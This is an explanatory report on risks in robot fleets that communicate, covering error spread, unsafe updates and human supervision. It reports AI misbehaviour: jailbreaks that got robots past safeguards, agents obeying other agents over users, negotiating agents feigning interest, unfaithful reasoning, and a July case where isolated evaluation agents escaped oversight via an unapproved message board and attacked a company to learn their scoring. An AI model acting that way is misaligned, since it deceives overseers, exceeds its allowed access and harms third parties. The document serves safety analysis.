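Robots can fall even when their messages are accurate and timely. In *Cooperative humanoid stretcher manipulation and locomotion*, McGill and Lee (2011) had two small DARwIn-OP humanoids pick up a stretcher and walk like the front and back halves of a four-legged animal. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the robots exchanged updates by radio 100 times a second and kept their steps within about 5 milliseconds of each other. They still struggled to keep the right distance apart, and fell after an average of 15.5 seconds. Steps taken at the same time can still differ in length. If one robot's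 steps were 2 millimetres longer than the other's, the distance between them would be off by 10 centimetres after 50 steps.

Louis Hawley and Wael Suleiman dealt with this problem in 2019 by giving two Nao robots compliant arms and a planner that adjusted their footsteps to correct the distance. The robots carried loads of up to half the mass of one robot, but only at about 2 centimetres per second. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues, who studied central control, tested what happens when the network is slow.

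### Many robots that rely on one source

A central controller can remove the delay between two robots, but both then depend on it. Suppose ten robots each have a 1% chance of wrongly judging an aisle to be clear. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong in about 0.4% of cases. If they all rely on one server with the same error rate, all ten will be wrong together in 1% of cases. The average number of mistaken robots is the same, but when the server is wrong, no robot is left to notice the mistake or help the others.

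Driverless cars have failed in this way. *WIRED* reported in 2022 that nearly 60 cars operated by Cruise had stopped around San Francisco after losing contact with a company server. Stopping is sensible for one car, but dozens of stopped cars can block a city's streets.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a similar problem for Waymo. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they should go. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog and added to congestion. Asking for help works well when one car has an unusual problem, but not when hundreds have the same problem at once. If five workers each take 30 seconds per request, 100 simultaneous requests take ten minutes to clear.

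Robots can also fail together without a central server. Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray showed in 2004 that more links between robots can speed up agreement but reduce the delay the group can tolerate. In their basic model, each robot keeps adjusting its value, such as its speed, towards those of its neighbours. The group settles only if the delay is shorter than

$$\frac{\pi}{2\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes the links, tends to grow as robots have more neighbours. For ten robots in a ring that correct their differences at a rate of one per second, $\lambda$ is 4 and the limit is 0.39 seconds. If every robot listens to every other, $\lambda$ is 10 and the limit is 0.16 seconds. Beyond that, the robots all respond to the same outdated differences, overshoot, and then correct too far in the other direction.

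One remedy is to let robots make more decisions for themselves. Nguyen and colleagues describe simulated soccer humanoids that chose their own roles. The robots took 2.3 seconds to switch roles, compared with 5.1 seconds under central coordination, and played just as well when the network lost more than half their messages. Robots can also stagger their broadcasts, as described earlier, so that a shared map doesn't go out of date for all of them at once.

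These measures don't help if every robot runs the same faulty policy. If the policy mistakes a glass door for an open passage, ten robots can look at the door separately and all agree that they can go through, so their agreement adds little evidence. A different kind of sensor, such as ultrasound, would be a better check than another robot with the same cameras and software.

### A wrong observation that seems confirmed

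An error can also seem more certain each time a robot repeats it. Suppose an aisle is blocked one time in ten, and a robot is nine times as likely to report a blockage when there is one as when there isn't. After $n$ independent reports, the odds that the aisle is blocked are

$$\tfrac{1}{9}\times 9^{\,n}$$

One robot's report of a blockage puts the probability of a blockage at 50%, and three independent reports raise it to 98.8%. But if the second and third robots only repeated what the first told them, the probability is still 50%. A robot that counts these reports as independent will be nearly certain of a blockage that only one robot claims to have seen.

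To prevent this, each report should include the name of the original observer and the time of the observation, and other robots should keep both when they pass it on. A robot that receives the same observation several times can then count it only once. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend that shared information include its source, scope and period of validity. This is easier with fixed message formats than with ordinary language, because a language model can summarise several messages as "aisle 3 is blocked" and leave out who saw the blockage and when. A record of the source doesn't help if the first robot was wrong and no other robot or person has checked.

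People can also introduce errors. Nguyen and colleagues describe a humanoid robot, ARMAR-6, that stores people's corrections and reuses them in similar situations without verifying them. They also describe a proposed framework in which correcting one robot could update the others. If a fleet had both features, a worker who mistakenly told one robot that a container was safe to tip could change how all the robots handled it.

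### Harmful updates

A model update can spread an error even further, because it changes how robots respond to everything they sense. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), sixteen two-armed robots contributed experience and human feedback to a shared vision-language-action model, then each received the updated model. Nguyen and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, but a model with that average could still have a dangerous fault that appears only in rare situations. None of the fleet-learning studies they compare examined how an unsafe update could spread.

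In some fleets, robots learn locally and send only their updates to a server, which combines them into a shared model. An attacker who controls one robot could send updates that corrupt this model. A defence called FedREDefense tries to reconstruct each update from a compact summary of what the robot learned. Genuine updates are easier to reconstruct than fabricated ones. But a robot with a misaligned camera would send a genuine update based on bad data, and this test would probably accept it.

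The most practical safeguard is to release an update in stages. The company installs it on a few robots, watches them, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. How much this reveals depends on how long the robots operate. If an update causes faults at random at an average rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of seeing at least one in $T$ hours is

$$1-e^{-rT}$$

Suppose the update causes one serious fall per 500 hours of operation. Five robots that run it for an eight-hour shift operate for a total of 40 hours, so the company has only an 8% chance of seeing a fall. If it then updates 200 robots, it should expect about three falls in the next shift. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall before the wider update, it would need about 1,500 hours of testing, or 75 hours on each of 20 robots.

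A staged release also can't catch a fault that depends on something absent from the test site, such as stairs or a wet floor, or a fault that an attacker has set to appear later. It also creates a temporary risk, because robots that look identical will behave differently. Nguyen and colleagues note that people's trust in one robot may extend to others in the fleet. A worker who has learned that one robot always gives way might step in front of a robot that doesn't yet have that update.

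### Words that can be data or commands

Conventional robot software can keep reports and orders apart. A fleet controller can accept a vehicle's position report and reject an order from the same vehicle, because the two arrive as different kinds of message. A language model receives everything as one sequence of text and images. It has to infer whether "take the pallets to the yard" is an order to the robot, part of an overheard conversation, or a label on a box, and it can get this wrong.

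Perlo and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this through what a robot sees as well as what it hears. A scene could lead a vision-language-action model to act dangerously in a way that checks on images or text alone would miss. They also cite research in which language-driven robots had the same weaknesses as the language models inside them.

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) reports that he and colleagues used only text to get several AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things. The robots refused directly malicious commands, but different wording got past their safeguards. The article is an opinion piece and gives no success rates, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

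A robot may be especially likely to act on a false or harmful message if it comes from a teammate. Robots trained only with honest partners have had no reason to learn to doubt them. For example, scrambled signals sent the food-finding robots the wrong way. A language model's safety training may also have focused on harmful requests from users. In 2025, Matteo Lupinacci and colleagues tested software agents rather than robots and found that some models refused a harmful request from a user but carried out the same request from another agent.

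Robots can also lose track of where an instruction came from as they pass it on. Suppose a robot reads "Leave this fire door open" on a sign and includes the instruction in a plan for its team. The next robot receives it as part of a teammate's plan, with no indication that it came from a sign anyone could have put up.

### Compromised robots

According to a survey by Nguyen and colleagues, Zhen Huang and colleagues found in a 2026 preprint that compromising one robot in a team controlled by language models can spread unsafe actions through the team's messages. The survey also cites evidence that self-interested agents can learn to send messages that harm others, much as robots in the food-and-poison experiments evolved to mislead others with their lights.

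A compromised robot can sometimes take control of others directly, without needing them to accept a false message. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness in the Bluetooth connection of several Unitree robots, including humanoids and four-legged models. It let someone within radio range take full control of a robot. That robot could then take over other vulnerable robots nearby without further human help. The researchers described this spread as a possibility and did not report an actual outbreak. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them.

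A widely shared video from 2024 is poor evidence that robots can talk each other into disobeying their owners. In it, a small robot called Erbai asks larger robots in a Shanghai showroom whether they are working overtime and invites them to come home with it. About a dozen follow it out. According to press reports, Erbai's maker had arranged the test with the larger robots' owner and had prepared some of the commands, including the one to go home. The maker said the rest of the conversation was unscripted. The video doesn't show why the robots left, and a programmed response to a phrase or a person with a remote control could have produced the same scene.

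Whether a harmful instruction spreads depends on how many robots receive it and how many act on it and pass it on. If each compromised robot reaches $k$ others and each of those has a probability $p$ of becoming compromised, the average number of new cases is

$$R = kp$$

If each misled robot contacts $k = 6$ others, and each of those has a probability $p = 0.2$ of being misled, then each misled robot misleads an average of $R = kp = 1.2$ others and the error can keep spreading. If a safeguard halves $p$, $R$ falls to 0.6 and, in a large fleet, an outbreak reaches an average of $1/(1-0.6) = 2.5$ robots, including the first. Limiting how many robots each one can contact also lowers $R$. The calculation assumes that robots respond independently. If they all run the same model, a message that misleads one will probably mislead most of them, so an average $p$ from tests with many different messages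 could be falsely reassuring.

### Checking the sender and limiting commands

Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message. In one common method, two robots share a secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a short code from the message and sends the two together. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ, so someone without the key can't forge a message or change one on the way. ROS 2, the messaging software discussed earlier, supports authentication, but users have to turn it on.

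If the whole fleet shares one key, any robot can impersonate any other, so each sender needs a key that other robots can't use to send messages in its name. An attacker can also record a genuine message and send it again. Its authentication code still matches, so the message must include a counter or timestamp that lets the receiver reject it as old.

Authentication proves who sent a message but doesn't prove that the message is true. A robot with a dirty lens can wrongly report that an aisle is clear, and the report will still pass authentication. An attacker who controls a robot can also use its key to send false messages, which other robots may trust more because they pass the check.

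A fleet should limit what each sender may ask for. A delivery robot might be allowed to report its position and ask others to slow down, but not to send them into a restricted area or change their software. Requests to slow down can have looser limits than requests to move, because a false request to slow down usually causes only a delay. However, an attacker could still use false slowdown requests to halt a warehouse or stop a robot in front of an emergency exit.

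These limits have two gaps. First, a false report can have the same effect as an order. A robot that isn't allowed to order another into an aisle can still get it to enter by falsely reporting that the aisle is clear. Second, an ordinary action can be harmful in the wrong place. Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water, which takes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A list of permitted actions that includes pouring would allow both.

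### Protection on board

Every robot therefore needs local protection that works when the network fails or delivers false messages. For a humanoid, Nguyen and colleagues include onboard balance control, limits on contact forces, filters that block unsafe movements, and ways to fall with less damage. Zhu and colleagues kept the fast part of balance control on the robot so that the robot could continue briefly using the last result from the server.

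A filter can limit how fast a robot's arm approaches a person, whatever instructions the robot has received. A simple version measures the distance $d$ between the arm and the person with the robot's own sensors and allows an approach speed of at most

$$v_{\max} = \alpha\,(d-d_{\min})$$

With a minimum distance $d_{\min}$ of 0.5 metres and $\alpha$ set to 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 1 metre away and at up to 0.2 metres per second from 0.6 metres. It may not come closer than 0.5 metres. The filter will slow the arm when the sensors detect someone, even if a teammate reports that nobody is there.

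The filter can't protect a person the sensors miss, and it can't stop a person from walking into the arm. It also doesn't check whether the robot is carrying the right box or whether a bottle contains water or acid, so a robot that relies on local protection alone may avoid hitting anyone and still do the wrong job.

Local protection can also fail because an attacker who gains full control of the robot, as the Unitree weakness allowed, may be able to switch off the filter. Barez therefore argues for safeguards that don't depend on the AI model, including a physical emergency brake. A brake can stop a wheeled robot safely in most places, but a humanoid that loses power will fall, perhaps onto someone nearby. A humanoid's emergency stop should halt the task and bring the robot into a stable position before cutting power. The controller that does this should run on separate hardware that the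 robot's other software can't change.

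## When people cannot follow what machines tell each other

An investigator tracing a false report through a fleet has to know what each robot sent to the next, but sometimes nobody can read the messages. This has four common causes, which press stories about "secret languages" tend to mix up.

People may be unable to follow machines' messages because there are too many to read, even when each one is simple. Suppose 200 warehouse robots each send their position ten times a second, as plain coordinates and a time. A person who spent two seconds on each message would need over an hour to read one second of traffic.

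The messages may use a compact code with a published key. In a demonstration called GibberLink, two voice agents switched from English to chirps that free software can turn back into text. Encrypted messages also need a key, but only the fleet's owner and the robots should have it.

Training may have produced a code that nobody chose. Facebook's negotiating agents, for example, began to repeat English words in ways that people wouldn't. The light signals that evolved in the robots that searched for food are another example.

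Finally, machines can send each other internal numbers instead of words. The simulated agents in *Decentralized Master-Mind* sent messages of 96 numbers, and only training determined what some of those numbers meant. Such messages are harder to study than a code made of words or pulses, because the same 96 numbers may never be sent twice. When a robot uses only a few pulses, an observer can list them and note when each one occurs.

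### Modem tones between two voice agents

Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built GibberLink at a 2025 hackathon hosted by ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices. Their video shows two software agents, not robots. One tries to book a hotel for a wedding, and the other handles the hotel's bookings. They begin in English. When the first mentions that it is an AI, the second suggests switching to GibberLink, and from then on viewers hear sounds like an old modem's.

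This code came from ggwave, a free program that sends data as sound; the agents didn't invent it. In answers reproduced in *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, Starkov explained that he and Pidkuiko had prompted each agent to switch to the code if it believed the other was also an AI that could use it. According to ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*, the prompts didn't tell either agent that it would be talking to an AI. To switch, an agent called a function that ended the voice call and started ggwave. The language models then carried on the same conversation.

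The program ggwave uses a simple code. It splits a message into groups of four bits and represents each group by one of 16 tones. For the first group, 0000 is a tone of 1,875 hertz and 0001 is a tone of 1,922 hertz. Six tones sound at once, so each burst carries three bytes. The receiver measures which frequencies are present and looks up the bits. Anyone can decode the sound by playing the video to a public web page, and the screens in the video also showed parts of the conversation as text.

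The tones aren't much faster than talking. They carry 8 to 16 bytes a second, while speech at 150 words a minute comes to about 15 letters and spaces a second. ElevenLabs quoted an employee's claim that the exchange was "80% more efficient" but didn't say what he had measured. Starkov mainly argued that generating human-like speech for another machine wastes computing power and money.

If two delivery robots used these tones in a corridor, a supervisor could use a phone to follow their messages. An attacker could also play false messages from a loudspeaker, because the tones don't prove who sent them.

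### Facebook's negotiating agents

The Facebook agents come closer to the popular idea of a private language. In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each agent was given its own values for the items, which added up to ten points, but not the other agent's values. The two negotiated a split by exchanging text messages, and both scored zero if they failed to agree.

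The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. This gave them fluent English but made them too willing to compromise. They then practised with another agent, and the training program raised the probability of words that had led to good deals. In some early experiments, nothing in this stage rewarded good English. An agent that repeated a word oddly and still got three balls from its partner became more likely to repeat the word again. When both agents were learning, the sender's habits and the receiver's responses could change together, and the agents drifted away from English.

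The fact-checking site Snopes reprinted a line in which one agent wrote "I can can I I everything else". Its partner answered that balls "have zero to me", then repeated "to me" several more times. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared this to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) translates a similar line as "I'll have three, and you have everything else." These readings are plausible, but a network can also repeat a word because it is stuck in a loop. Researchers could check by changing the number of repetitions and seeing whether the partner gave up a different number of items. Lowe and colleagues recommend this kind of test.

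Lewis and colleagues made two changes to keep the agents to English. They let only one agent learn and kept its partner as it was after imitating people. A message that would have puzzled a person was then likely to puzzle the partner too, and cost the sender points. They also had the learning agent go back to imitating people once after every four updates from practice. The combined effect was roughly to maximise

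$$\text{points from the deal} + \lambda \times \text{likeness to human messages}$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, drifting away from English costs nothing.

With these changes, the agent's language stayed close to that of people. One measure is perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts what a person will write next. It was 5.47 for the agent that only imitated people and 5.86 for the one that also practised. Lewis and colleagues point out that even this small difference may come from different bargaining choices rather than worse English. The practised agent beat the imitator by 7.1 points to 4.2 on average, but people beat it by 5.0 to 4.3.

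Facebook mentioned in its June 2017 announcement that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating" when both were learning. Press coverage became more dramatic over the summer. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) called the two chatbots robots, though they had no bodies. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) mocked the coverage, including an Australian broadcaster's talk of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

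The press correctly reported that the agents had strayed from English and that the researchers had stopped this, but it got the reason wrong. Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was continuing. The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they stopped the experiments in which the agents didn't use English as people do. A Facebook spokesperson quoted in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* gave a similar explanation and stressed that the system was an experiment, not a product.

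Agents' messages can also stay grammatical while the words drift in meaning. Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela studied this in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019). Their agents translated French into German by way of English, and were rewarded in training only for the German. Rewarding fluent English as well kept the sentences grammatical, but words could still take on the wrong meanings. Tying the English to pictures helped to preserve its meaning. Engineers could do something similar with robots that have cameras, by penalising a robot in training whenever it reports a blocked aisle while its camera shows a clear one.

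Drift would be a bigger problem in a fleet that kept learning after release, because the robots' messages could change after engineers last checked them. Kahn expects that such agents, if they had to cooperate, might well develop ways of communicating that people would struggle to decipher.

### Messages made of internal numbers

Language models can pass information to each other without words. A model represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers. To write, it uses the latest vector to assign a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, then picks one. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so each pick conveys at most 17 bits. The vector has 4,096 numbers, usually stored at 16 bits each, for a total of 65,536 bits. Many of those bits may be of no use to another model, but the difference explains why researchers want models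 to pass on the vectors themselves.

In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Tianyu Fu and colleagues had one language model give another the numbers it had stored while reading a text. A small network converted them into a form that the second model could use. The models answered questions somewhat more accurately than when they exchanged text, and about twice as fast. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Jiaru Zou and colleagues passed internal numbers between agents without training a converter, and reported a roughly fourfold increase in speed.

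Both studies used language models without bodies. In Zhang and Emu's arithmetic test, a model did about as well when it wrote a vector message to itself, so better scores don't prove that the vectors carry much information from one agent to another.

People can sometimes translate these messages. In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), named after a nickname for vector messages, Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein treated two messages as equivalent if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. In simplified form, the difference between a vector message $v$ and a phrase $w$ is

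$$D(v,w) = \sum_s P(s \mid v)\,\log_2 \frac{P(s \mid v)}{P(s \mid w)}$$

where $s$ runs over the possible situations. The best translation is the phrase with the smallest difference.

Suppose a robot's records show that the aisle was blocked 90% of the time when it sent a particular kind of vector. An engineer compares this with how often the aisle is blocked when people use certain phrases:

| Phrase | Aisle is blocked when people use it | Difference from the vector message |
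|---|---|---|
| "It's blocked" | 95% | 0.03 bits |
| "It may be blocked" | 60% | 0.33 bits |
| "It's clear" | 5% | 3.43 bits |

The translation would be "It's blocked". But the method always picks the nearest phrase, however poor the match, and considers only the situations the engineer listed. If the vector also signals that the sender is about to reverse, and the engineer's list covers only the state of the aisle, the translation will leave out the reversing.

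A newer approach is to train a language model to answer questions about another model's vectors. Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested such models in *Activation Oracles* (2025). The models could often identify things another model had learned in training, even when those things didn't appear in the text that model was reading. A supervisor might one day ask such a model what a robot has just told its partner. The answer could be fluent but wrong, so engineers would have to check it against what the robots do. They could alter the message until the model's answer changed from "blocked" to "clear", then see whether the receiving robot went in. They would have to repeat these checks after every update, because retraining can change what the vectors mean.

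### Does unreadable exchange defeat oversight?

The worry behind the stories about secret languages can be put as an argument:

1. People can oversee machines only if they understand what the machines are doing.
2. They can understand machines that communicate only if they can read the messages.
3. So people can't oversee machines whose messages they can't read.

The first premise is slightly too strong, because oversight includes stopping a machine, and a worker can press an emergency stop without understanding anything about the robot. A weaker version is true, because she needs some understanding to know when to press it, and engineers need more to fix what went wrong.

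The second premise is much more doubtful, since people can check what robots do without knowing what they told each other. A supervisor can see a cart enter an aisle with a person in it, and a limit on how fast an arm may approach someone works regardless of what messages the robot has received. Behaviour is the only thing to check when robots coordinate by watching each other, as Figure claims its bed-making humanoids do. Robots are easier to oversee than software agents in this respect because cameras and bystanders can see much of what they do.

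Behaviour can reveal a plan too late, though. Suppose three robots each put a pallet in a permitted place, and together the pallets block a fire exit. Each robot has followed its rules, and the problem becomes visible only when the third pallet is down. Somebody who could read the plan would know about the problem before the first robot moved. A camera that checks for a clear path to the exit would also catch it, but only if somebody had thought to install one.

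People can also decode many messages that they can't read directly. They can decode GibberLink completely and use a search program to find the relevant messages among thousands of position reports, but they can decode trained codes and vectors only partly. Translators for these codes and vectors learn from examples, and the messages that matter most may be rare. If robots send a certain warning once in 10,000 exchanges, a record of 50,000 exchanges will contain about five examples.

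People can also misunderstand messages that they can read. Lewis and colleagues' agents sometimes pretended in plain English to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could concede it later. Nobody had programmed them to do this. A supervisor who read every word could still have been wrong about what the agents valued.

Language models can also leave things that influenced their answers out of their written reasoning. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

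Readers can make the opposite mistake and see a plot where there is none. In early 2026, some software agents on Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, seemed to ask for encrypted channels that people couldn't read. Kahn argues that the models were probably imitating science fiction and the habits of human forum users. He also reports that one researcher traced two of the most widely shared screenshots to people marketing messaging apps, and that a third showed a post that didn't exist. A real but less noticeable danger came from hidden instructions intended to make other agents do something harmful, which one analysis found in 2.6% of posts.

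Unreadable messages remove one source of early warning and make it harder to find out afterwards why several robots acted together, but people still have other ways to oversee the robots. Engineers should still prefer readable messages wherever they are fast enough. A false report in words is easier to catch than one in vectors, because a supervisor can compare "the aisle is clear" with the camera images. For most robot tasks, a small gain in accuracy wouldn't justify losing this check.

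### An unsanctioned message board

People also can't follow an exchange if they don't know it is taking place. METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, described such a case in a brief investigation published in August 2026. The previous month, about 1,200 of OpenAI's software agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking abilities. They were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR, the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

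METR could work out afterwards what the agents had been trying to do, so a secret language doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to oversight. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Even with full access to the board, one person spending 20 seconds on each item would have needed almost 390 hours, or about ten working weeks, to read it all.

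Robots in a fleet often share a map, a file store or a library of saved plans, and any place where one robot can write and another can read could become a message board. Companies that run robots should list these places and measure how much data passes through them. If robots that are supposed to work separately suddenly start writing a lot to the same file, that is a warning sign even if nobody can read the file. Some fleets also use language models to plan the robots' work, and these models have much in common with the agents in the July case.

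Other features of the case apply less easily to robots. The evaluation was about hacking, so the agents had hacking tools, while a delivery robot may be able to do little except drive and lift. A company can start hundreds of software agents in moments, but it has to build or buy every extra robot. People would probably also notice if a large number of robots left their work and gathered somewhere.

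Robots would be harder to deal with in two ways. Cutting off their network connection wouldn't isolate them completely, because they could still communicate by sight and sound, by pushing on the same object or by leaving marks on the floor. And a robot can injure someone in less than a second, so finding out a week later what it had been telling the others wouldn't help that person.

### Robots that talk so people can hear

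Robots can speak to each other aloud so that people can follow the exchange, as they do with Google's "send_message" function. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Language Environment*, interviewed 52 people about this after a role-playing exercise in virtual reality. The participants cleaned a virtual apartment in groups of four. One played the human, one played a robot vacuum cleaner, and two played robots with an arm. They could talk freely during the exercise.

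Several participants liked hearing the robots talk to each other because they could more easily tell what the robots were doing, and so could help or step in. One thought it made the robots more accountable. Others thought it was unnecessary. They wanted robots to exchange data through the cloud, which would be faster, and to speak only when necessary. Some found the idea eerie, especially with nobody else in the room, and compared it to having extra people in the house. One worried that a robot could mistake a conversation for a command.

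The interviews can't show which view is more common. Liu and colleagues identify four participants who valued the chance to help or intervene and three who preferred a faster method such as the cloud. All 52 participants were between 18 and 34, and they had spent about 20 minutes with other people pretending to be robots. People who lived with talking robots for a month might get used to them or turn the sound off.

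The exercise also made listening more useful than it might be with real robots. The players had to coordinate by talking, so anyone who listened heard the actual plan. A real robot could send its plan by radio and give the people nearby a separate spoken version that leaves something out. Google's function avoids this problem by speaking the same text it delivers.

Speech is probably most useful when a person nearby could act on it. A robot that says "I'm bringing the table through the door" gives people time to move or object, but it can send its battery level over the network and record it in a written log. Robots should accept orders from other robots only over an authenticated connection, so that a neighbour's robot doesn't act on a conversation it overhears about moving a table.

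## How people can supervise robots that communicate

Even if robots exchange only messages that people can read, someone needs the time to read them and the power to act on them. Philosophers and engineers discuss this as "meaningful human control". Supervisors have it when they understand enough about what the robots are doing, can intervene in time, and can fairly be held responsible for the result.

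The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a philosophical basis with two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the moral reasons that matter in its situation. For example, a cart that slows down near people responds to a good reason even if nobody is steering it. A system meets the tracing condition if its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who designs or uses it and properly understands it. A cart that stops when somebody presses a button fails this condition if nobody involved knows what the button does.

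Neither condition requires a person to approve every movement, and such approval can achieve very little. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that involving a person doesn't guarantee effective control when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

*Meaningful human control* (2021) translates the two conditions into four properties for designers. The system needs explicit limits on where and how it may act. People and robots need a compatible understanding of each other's tasks and abilities. The responsible people need both the ability and the authority to control the robots. The robots' actions must be linked to people who know they are responsible. The paper describes these properties as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

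Measuring whether a supervisor really has control is harder. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, consider a robot that leaves morally sensitive decisions to a person and makes the rest itself. The robot will sometimes keep a decision it should have handed over, which counts as a hit if the person takes the decision back and a miss otherwise. For example, a person with 14 hits and 6 misses would have caught 70% of these mistakes. The proposal came out of a discussion among five experts, so it still needs testing. Researchers could adapt it to fleets by adding false "aisle clear" reports to a simulation and counting how many the supervisor catches before a robot acts on them.

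### How many robots one person can handle

Suppose each robot asks for help three times an hour and each request takes 1.5 minutes. Twenty robots then need 90 minutes of attention per hour, which one person can't provide. Ten robots need 45 minutes, which looks comfortable, but their requests won't arrive one after another. If $N$ robots each send $r$ requests an hour and a request takes $s$ minutes, the supervisor is busy for a share

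$$\rho = \frac{N\,r\,s}{60}$$

of the time. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait before he can turn to one is

$$W = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

| Robots | Attention needed per hour | Supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.5 min | 37.5% | 0.9 min |
| 10 | 45 min | 75% | 4.5 min |
| 12 | 54 min | 90% | 13.5 min |
| 20 | 90 min | More than is possible | Keeps growing |

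The real waits would be somewhat shorter, because a robot that is already waiting doesn't ask again. But robots that depend on each other's messages may get stuck at the same time. If one false report of a blocked aisle stops ten carts at once, the last will wait 13.5 minutes for help. Even the shortest wait in the table is far too long to prevent a collision or a fall, so the robots need a local fallback for those.

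The calculation also leaves out the time a supervisor needs to work out what is happening around each robot before helping it. If that takes 30 seconds, each request takes two minutes and ten robots take up the supervisor's whole hour.

Some tasks need much less attention. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a person had to help a single robot with four tasks, and estimated that ten such robots would need 8.5% to 30.8% of one person's time. The paper did not test ten robots together, and it warns that these averages don't give a maximum for simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

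Researchers call the number of robots that one person can supervise "fan-out". Wong and Seet (2017), in *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, describe an early model of it by Jacob Crandall and colleagues. The model uses the time a robot can safely be ignored, $NT$, and the time a person needs to get it working well again, $IT$. In its simplest form,

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

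In the example, a robot works for 18.5 minutes and then needs 1.5 minutes of help, which gives a fan-out of 13.3. If a company used this figure to set staffing, a person supervising 13 robots would have 90 seconds an hour to spare. A later model by Leonard Breslow and colleagues accounts for the time the person takes to notice and for several robots needing help at once. It could predict when such overlaps would happen, so software could warn the supervisor or slow some of the robots down first.

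### What happens to the supervisor's attention

Experiments reviewed by Wong and Seet suggest that supervision gets harder as the number of robots grows. In one study, people's workload was significantly higher with four mobile robots than with one or two. In another, workload rose significantly when people had to manage eight. In a third, going from four robots to eight also reduced situation awareness, which is how well people perceive and understand what is happening and anticipate what will happen next. The tasks and interfaces differed, so these results don't establish a maximum number of robots that a person can supervise.

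More automation reduces the number of requests, but it can also make the supervisor worse at handling those that remain. In one of the reviewed studies, people with an automatic aid for detecting targets relied on it too much and did worse than people without it. In another, people who steered two robots by remote control anticipated events better than people whose robots had more autonomy. So a supervisor who gets only two requests an hour may have plenty of time to intervene but little idea of what is going on. Periods of manual control can help supervisors maintain their skills.

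Robots that coordinate through their own messages spare the supervisor the work of coordinating them, which can increase steeply as the fleet grows. But if the coordination fails, the supervisor has to understand arrangements the robots made on their own.

Better displays can help a little. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that touch feedback, alone or added to a visual display, improved participants' ratings of their own awareness without increasing workload. However, people can feel well informed when they aren't. *Impact of Interruptions* (2023) found that interruptions increased the workload people reported, especially interruptions from outside the supervision task. A company whose robot supervisor also answers the phone should count that time as part of the supervisor's workload.

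Taking robots away from an overloaded supervisor may not reduce their workload immediately. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) found signs that workload stayed elevated while the number of robots slowly fell, though performance hardly suffered. Larger reductions seemed to avoid the effect. The participants only monitored the robots, which is usually less demanding than solving a robot's problems.

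Software can also decide which robot gets help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, tested this with 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, which were programs rather than people. Apart from an initial period, their best method sent help first to robots that could not continue, then to those most uncertain about what to do, and then to those at greatest risk of getting stuck. They scored each method by

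$$\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{tasks completed}}{1+\text{human time spent}}$$

where $M$ is the number of supervisors and $N$ the number of robots. The method scored up to 8.8 times higher than the alternatives. In a physical test with four robot arms pushing blocks and two people helping them, it still came out ahead, but only by a small margin. One reason may be that a robot can be uncertain because several actions are equally good, in which case it doesn't need help.

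This experiment did not cover fleets that communicate. Hoque and colleagues assumed that supervisors had perfect awareness and could switch between robots instantly, that the network caused no delays, and that the robots didn't coordinate with each other. Their score also rewards productivity rather than safety. In the initial period, the method deliberately left stuck robots idle so that supervisors could teach others, which is sensible when the task involves blocks but not when a robot is stuck in front of an emergency exit. In a fleet that shares information, the software should also account for how many robots rely on the one in trouble. A cart with a possibly faulty camera may be in no danger itself, but its reports could send ten others into an occupied aisle.

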